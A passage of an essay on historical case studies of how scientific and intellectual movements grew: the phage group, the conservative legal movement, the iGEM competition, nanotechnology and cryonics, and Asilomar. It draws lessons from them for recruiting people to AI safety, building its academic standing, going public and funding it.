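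At first, most researchers used phages and bacteria they had isolated themselves, so results from different laboratories were hard to compare. In 1944 Delbrück negotiated a "phage treaty", in which his colleagues agreed to concentrate on seven phages that all infect the same strain of *E. coli*. Newcomers could then add directly to everyone else's results.

The next year he held the first of 26 annual summer courses at Cold Spring Harbor, a laboratory on Long Island. Applicants for the first course had to pass a test on large numbers, basic calculus and exponential functions. Students did experiments themselves, and Maloy (2024), in *Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory Courses in Phage and Bacterial Genetics*, credits this training and the manuals that followed with spreading new methods to laboratories around the world. The physicist Leo Szilard took the course in 1947. Szilard later steered the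 young Karl Gordon Lark towards it, and Lark (2015) recalled asking for work there to pay the tuition. The laboratory had no jobs but gave him a place.

More than 400 people took the course. Of the roughly 130 who attended the first ten sessions, at least 30 became recognised researchers on phages or bacterial genetics, according to a National Academy of Sciences memoir. That is about 23%, which looks much better than Georgia Tech's 9%, but many of Delbrück's students were already trained scientists looking for a new problem. The memoir says only that the course must at least have confirmed their interest. Caltech's account of Delbrück's Nobel Prize calls taking the course a "sine qua non" (an essential step). If everyone serious about phage took it, nearly every successful phage researcher would be a former student even if the course had changed nobody's career.

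Erwin Schrödinger's book *What Is Life?* also drew people in by making physicists curious about genes, and about half of the recruits before 1953 came from the physical sciences. James Watson, a biologist by training, said the book's portrait of Delbrück was his main incentive. Creager (2010), in *The paradox of the phage group*, adds that charities fighting polio and cancer paid for virus research before the American government spent much on basic biomedical science. Delbrück could therefore offer recruits a funded field.

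The phage group's importance is also easy to exaggerate. *"Molecular Biology"—Pleonasm or Denotation for a Discipline of Its Own?* notes that scientists wrote the early histories of molecular biology themselves and favoured groups that were easy to identify. *Internationalism and the History of Molecular Biology* treats the phage group as one of several centres that formed an international network after the war. Another was the British research unit where Watson and Francis Crick worked out the structure of DNA.

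The shared experimental system also left out lysogeny, in which a phage can lie dormant inside a bacterium for generations. The seven phages in the treaty normally kill their hosts instead. *William C. Summers, The American Phage Group* (Arun, 2024) reports Summers's finding that the group excluded lysogeny because it interfered with their agenda. André Lwoff studied it in Paris and shared a Nobel Prize in 1965, four years before Delbrück and Luria got theirs. AI safety researchers who all run experiments on the same few models can compare results more easily, but they may likewise miss behavior that those models don't show.

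### The conservative legal movement

In the 1970s, liberals dominated American law schools and public-interest law firms. Teles's *The Rise of the Conservative Legal Movement* (2008) is the standard history of how conservatives built a rival network, mostly by trial and error.

Their first big success was law and economics, the use of economic reasoning to analyse legal rules. Henry Manne, a law professor, taught economics to other law professors in seminars lasting several weeks. From 1976 he also ran a two-week course for federal judges, and by 1990 about 40% of them had attended one of his seminars. According to Muehlhauser, 16 of the 33 economists who studied law on a fellowship Manne organised found academic posts.

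Conservative law firms did much worse at first. They organised by region and depended on local businessmen, who tended to abandon free-market principles when government intervention suited their companies. In 1980 Michael Horowitz wrote a blunt report for the Scaife Foundation, a conservative funder. He advised conservatives to organise around issues, move most of their work near Washington, rely less on business and compete for people in universities. Several foundations then redirected their funding. The firms that followed this advice won important cases before the Supreme Court, which the earlier firms had rarely done.

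Conservative students founded the Federalist Society in 1982. Its chapters held debates and talks, where students who came for the arguments also met professors, judges and future colleagues. These networks later helped Republican administrations find people for government posts and the courts. Muehlhauser quotes Teles's view that the networks were a valuable by-product of events people attended for the intellectual stimulation. Students who suspect that a discussion is mainly meant to recruit them may not come back.

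Conservative funders were unusually patient. Philanthropy Daily reports that the heads of three leading conservative foundations stayed in their posts for decades and gave small grants to many projects, expecting most to fail. Teles calls this way of giving "spread betting". The foundation heads also introduced the people they funded to each other.

It is hard to say how much the student chapters changed. Most of today's Supreme Court justices have had ties to the Federalist Society, but Republican presidents wanted conservative judges and would have found some without it. *What Consequences Do Ideas Have* connects the movement's rise to the decline of the New Deal political order and to Reagan's presidency. *Lessons from the Rise of Legal Conservatism* also faults Teles for neglecting social conservatives, who had their own plans for the courts. Money alone doesn't explain the result, since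 liberal legal work had far more of it, as Levine points out in *Steve Teles’ The Rise of the Conservative Legal Movement*.

The evidence on Manne's course for judges is much better. *Ideas Have Consequences* (Ash, Chen and Naidu, 2026) compared how judges' decisions changed after the course with how other judges' decisions changed over the same period. Courts assign cases more or less at random, so judges who had taken the course shouldn't have received different kinds of cases. Places went to whoever applied first, and the course was oversubscribed for most of its first decade, so Manne couldn't choose sympathetic judges. After the course, judges used more economic language, ruled against regulatory agencies more often and gave more severe criminal sentences.

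Ash and colleagues can't completely rule out that judges applied to the course just as their views were changing. Some judges also took advanced courses, which may account for part of the effect. And the offer was attractive, since judges stayed at a beachside hotel with all expenses paid, largely by companies and pro-business foundations, and could bring their families. Even so, this is the strongest causal evidence in any of the five cases. It shows that a short course can influence people who already hold power, but it is little guide to the effect of student chapters. The study also measures only whether the course influenced judges, and anyone who thought American sentences were already too long would regard part of that influence as harmful.

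### Safety inside a student competition

Synthetic biologists try to engineer living cells from standard genetic parts. Their International Genetically Engineered Machine (iGEM) competition began as a class at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in January 2003. Five American universities entered teams in 2004, and by the late 2010s more than 300 teams from around the world took part each year.

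A team, usually of undergraduates, chooses a problem and designs an organism to solve it. In 2006, for example, students at Edinburgh designed bacteria to detect arsenic in drinking water. Teams build their designs from a shared collection of DNA parts, add new parts to it and present their results to judges. Like Delbrück's treaty, the collection helps people build on each other's work. But many teams have tested or described their parts poorly, so later teams can't always rely on them.

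Every team has to tell iGEM which organisms and parts it uses, what could go wrong and how it will protect people. Teams can freely use organisms on an approved list but need permission for others, and nothing they engineer may be released outside the laboratory. Judges also assess how well a team has considered its project's effects on society, so a student who mainly wants to win still has a reason to talk to farmers, doctors or regulators.

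iGEM therefore recruits people because they want to build things and teaches them safety along the way. AI safety groups usually start with people who are worried about the risks and teach them the technical skills they need. The iGEM approach can reach students who would never join a safety club. An AI competition could do the same by requiring every team to test its system for dangerous behaviour before entering it.

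The iGEM competition has probably helped synthetic biology grow, but much of the evidence consists of team counts and stories about former participants. Students who give up a summer to engineer bacteria were already likely to go into biology. Ginkgo Bioworks, a well-known company in the field, came from the same MIT circle as iGEM, so its success may reflect the talent of that circle more than the effect of the competition. The evidence on safety is even weaker, because completing a form for a judge doesn't show that someone will be careful ten years later. iGEM has also taught thousands of people to engineer organisms, which would increase the risk if the safety lessons didn't last.

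Synthetic biology had a student competition well before it had a summer course at Cold Spring Harbor. *Ten Years of the Synthetic Biology Summer Course at Cold Spring Harbor* traces the course, which started in 2013, to a conversation at a social gathering after a 2011 conference in China. The phage group, by contrast, began with advanced training for scientists.

### Nanotechnology and cryonics

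In *Engines of Creation* (1986), Eric Drexler told general readers about molecular nanotechnology, a proposal to build objects atom by atom with tiny machines called assemblers. He also warned that machines able to copy themselves might spread out of control. Molecular nanotechnology became famous but attracted little research money and few chemists.

The American government launched its National Nanotechnology Initiative in 2000 and wrote it into law in 2003. Most of the initiative's money went to chemistry and materials science, and Drexler had little part in it. In late 2003 he debated the Nobel Prize-winning chemist Richard Smalley in the magazine *Chemical and Engineering News*. Smalley argued that the fingers of a mechanical arm would be too bulky and sticky to place atoms one at a time. Drexler replied that his designs didn't need such fingers. Smalley also accused Drexler and his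 supporters of frightening children.

Cryonics is the practice of freezing people after death in the hope that future doctors can revive them. Robert Ettinger made it widely known with *The Prospect of Immortality* (1964). Most scientists who studied the freezing of cells and tissues shunned it. By one cryonicist's account, they labelled its supporters frauds, passed over colleagues associated with it and threatened to boycott the only supplier of suitable storage vessels. Their professional society also changed its rules to keep cryonicists out. Companies had preserved only about 250 people by the time of Muehlhauser's review.

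Muehlhauser noticed that supporters of both ideas had courted the public before doing much technical work, and had been dismissive of the scientists they most needed to recruit. Those scientists resented the attention the ideas received, and some wrongly assumed it had brought in a lot of money. This agrees with the last of Frickel and Gross's propositions, because a book that insults chemists is badly framed for recruiting them, even if it excites the public.

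But Muehlhauser is very uncertain whether any of this slowed the fields down. Scientists may have rejected both ideas simply because they thought neither would work. Drexler had also published a technical paper in 1981, five years before his popular book, so he hadn't gone to the public first. People had another reason to distrust cryonics after it emerged in 1979 that a Californian cryonics society had let bodies in its vault thaw. More tactful advocates might have made fewer enemies, but they would still have had to persuade biologists that frozen bodies could be revived.

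### Asilomar and the Cambridge panel

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms. Paul Berg at Stanford planned an experiment that might have put genes from a monkey virus, which causes tumours in rodents, into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. His student Janet Mertz described the plan in 1971 at a Cold Spring Harbor summer course. Robert Pollack, an instructor there, was alarmed and telephoned Berg, who postponed the experiment.

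In July 1974 Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to postpone the most worrying experiments until they understood the risks better. About 140 researchers met the following February at Asilomar, a conference centre in California. They agreed to match precautions to the estimated danger, from ordinary good practice up to sealed laboratories. For many experiments they also wanted biological containment, which meant using bacteria too weak to survive outside the laboratory. In June 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of biomedical research, issued rules for its grantees that took much the same approach.

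The scientists' initiative very probably caused these rules, because each step led directly to the next within two years and few others were asking for them in 1974. Whether the rules prevented any harm is much less clear. The experiments turned out to be safer than many had feared, and NIH began relaxing its rules within a few years. The organisers had made agreement easier by leaving biological weapons and the genetic modification of humans off the agenda.

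The public had little say at Asilomar but soon became involved. In 1976 Harvard planned a laboratory for moderately risky experiments in Cambridge, Massachusetts. The mayor, Alfred Vellucci, held heated public hearings, and the city council asked for a temporary halt. The city then appointed a review board of eight residents, none of them researchers in the field. The board included a nurse, a doctor, a nun, a structural engineer and a former mayor, who chaired it.

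The board met for about four months. Its members questioned scientists on both sides of a sharp dispute and had to learn enough biology to follow it. In January 1977 they recommended allowing the research under the NIH rules with some extra safeguards. The council made these recommendations law the following month.

The board had more influence than most of the citizens' panels that have discussed AI, because the city had already stopped the work and was waiting for the board's answer. It couldn't show what all residents thought, but it gave both sides a decision they could accept. Cambridge later became a centre of the biotechnology industry, so the extra safeguards evidently didn't drive it away, though Harvard and MIT would have attracted companies in any case.

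### Recruits, standing, publicity and money

The cases differ in four choices that AI safety organisations also have to make.

| Case | Early recruits | Academic standing | Appeal to the public | Main money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phage group | trained scientists | university posts | little | health charities, universities |
| Legal movement | professors and judges, then students | posts at leading law schools | limited | a few foundations, business |
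| Synthetic biology (iGEM) | undergraduates | teams based at universities | through student projects | team fees, universities, sponsors |
| Nanotechnology and cryonics | general readers | little | early | philanthropists |
| Recombinant DNA | leading researchers | already had it | before most of the experiments | government grants |

New fields gained influence soonest when their organisers started with people who already had authority. A judge could use what Manne taught in the next case, whereas a first-year law student might need 25 years to become a judge. People who expect AI to change the world within a few years should therefore put more effort into recruiting regulators, civil servants and senior researchers than first-year students. Such people are hard to attract to an eight-week course, but a well-run two-week course might suit them.

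AI safety would be harder than economics to teach this way. Manne's lecturers included Milton Friedman and Paul Samuelson, and much of what they taught was standard theory. Ash and colleagues think economics was especially persuasive because it is a rigorous social science. A course on AI risk would have to cover questions that leading researchers still dispute, and officials might trust it less if it left out the disagreement.

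Frickel and Gross's idea about high-status supporters is useful here, but such supporters seem to help most when the people who have to change already respect them. Marvin Minsky, a pioneer of AI, supported Drexler and wrote the foreword to his book, but he had much less influence among chemists. Berg, by contrast, was asking fellow molecular biologists to restrain their own work.

**Academic standing.** Bioethics comes closest to a natural comparison, because new treatments such as heart transplants raised similar moral questions in America and Europe. The American Medical Association largely left ethics to each doctor's conscience, so when courts and officials wanted guidance, they turned to philosophers, theologians and lawyers. European medical societies kept their authority over ethics, and outsiders there had less influence. Muehlhauser takes this explanation from the historian Robert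 Baker.

The American newcomers also wrote the textbooks. In a 1972 survey, none of the 94 medical schools that replied required a course in medical ethics. By 1984, 84% of schools required one, and teachers used what the bioethicists had written because hardly anything else was available.

AI safety may have had a similar opportunity when most machine-learning academics ignored it. That opportunity is smaller now that AI companies, governments and AI ethics researchers all have their own views on what safety means. The field therefore needs good relations with people who already have some standing in the subject. Cryonics shows how badly such relations can go, even if its scientific claims were the main problem.

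Going public early isn't always a mistake. Berg's group did so before anyone had been hurt and before most of the experiments had taken place. But the signatories were experts who proposed to delay their own research, so it was hard to accuse them of seeking attention for an untested idea. Drexler, by contrast, asked people to believe in a technology that experts in the closest fields thought impossible.

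American environmentalists also succeeded with a broad public. Between 1965 and 1970, the share of people who told Gallup that reducing pollution should get more government attention rose from 17% to 53%. That increase is much larger than AI's recent rise as a priority in the polls, although the questions differ. It helped that people could see and smell pollution. A theory about winning over other scholars can't explain a movement like this, and campaigners for a pause in AI development have more in common with environmentalists than with the phage group.

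Large sums of money haven't guaranteed large effects. Muehlhauser estimates that $10–20 million helped bioethics transform medical ethics by the end of the 1970s. The John A. Hartford Foundation had spent $451 million on the care of older people by 2012, which clearly enlarged the speciality but didn't transform medicine to the same degree. The bioethicists were luckier in their timing, since courts and officials needed answers just as the first research centres opened.

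Conservative foundations gave at least $4.45 million to law and economics between 1985 and 1989, or about $9 million in 2017 dollars. Allowing for inflation of roughly 30% since then,

$9 million × 1.3 ÷ 5 years ≈ $2.3 million a year.

Coefficient Giving's capacity-building team gave away about 60 times as much in 2025. The older figure is a minimum and covers only one branch of the conservative movement, but AI safety does not seem short of money compared with its predecessors.

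The source of the money may matter more. The legal movement had several foundations, so someone turned down by one could ask another. That is harder in AI safety, which has one main funder. Some funders also stand to gain from the policies they support. Muehlhauser thinks that neoliberalism, the revival of free-market economics after the 1930s, succeeded partly because its policies favoured large companies and wealthy people who could pay to promote it. AI safety's main demands would cost the AI industry money, so the industry is unlikely to support the strictest of them.

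Teles disagrees with those who want AI safety programmes to measure their effects more rigorously. He argues that the conservative funders did well by relying on personal judgement, because precise measures often miss a slow change in opinion. But some of the same funders had earlier spent millions on law firms that achieved little, and they changed course only after Horowitz examined the firms' work and told them plainly what was wrong. The foundations' patience worked because they also listened to harsh criticism. An AI safety funder could commission and publish a similar report without waiting years for data on careers.

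### Why the lessons may not carry over

Historians write more about fields that succeeded, so an excellent 1945 summer course on a promising idea may now be forgotten. Quality Research International's *Social Research Glossary*, summarising work on how scientific groups develop, says that "most groups are not successful". A list of what successful fields did will therefore include many things that failed fields did too.

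Muehlhauser's cases include two failures, nanotechnology and cryonics, but these only partly offset the bias towards fields that succeeded, because there are just two and they resemble each other. He also chose his cases partly because good sources were available, which again favours fields that grew large enough to attract historians.

Five cases are too few to separate the effects of the four choices. Even with only two options per choice, there would be 16 possible combinations, and five cases can cover at most five. Nanotechnology and cryonics sought public attention early, lacked academic standing and made claims that most experts doubted. Any one of these alone might have held them back. Historians could learn more by comparing pairs of fields that differed in only one respect, as American and European bioethics nearly did.

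AI safety may also have less time than these earlier movements had. Someone who expects human-level AI by 2030 can't wait for students to become professors. Thirteen years passed between Delbrück's meeting with Luria and the discovery of DNA's structure, and the Federalist Society was more than three decades old before judges from its network held a firm majority on the Supreme Court. The theory of scientific movements describes how people gain prestige and stable institutions over periods like these.

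Asilomar and the Cambridge board took months rather than decades, but the organisers at Asilomar didn't have to build a field first. Only a limited number of laboratories could do the work, most of the American ones depended on government grants, and the leading researchers knew each other. The best-equipped AI laboratories, by contrast, belong to companies that compete for customers and don't need public research grants. An agreement among their scientists wouldn't be binding unless the companies or a government adopted it.

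Companies that build frontier models also compete for AI safety researchers, often offering far more than a nonprofit could pay, whereas a young phage researcher in 1950 could hardly have left for a phage company. Industry soon drew in recombinant DNA researchers too. Herbert Boyer, who co-invented the technique, co-founded Genentech in 1976, and within a few years many leading molecular biologists had ties to companies. NIH was relaxing its rules in the same period. The reassuring safety record explains this better than commercial interests do, but scientists with shares in a company had an additional reason to welcome the change.

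iGEM is probably the closest of the five cases to AI safety's present position, because biotechnology companies hire many of the people it trains. If the safety habits students learn in the competition persist, former participants should report accidents and refuse risky projects more often than colleagues with similar training who never competed. A survey of biotechnology staff could test this fairly cheaply. The result would also give some indication of whether former MATS fellows are likely to remain cautious after several years at an AI company.
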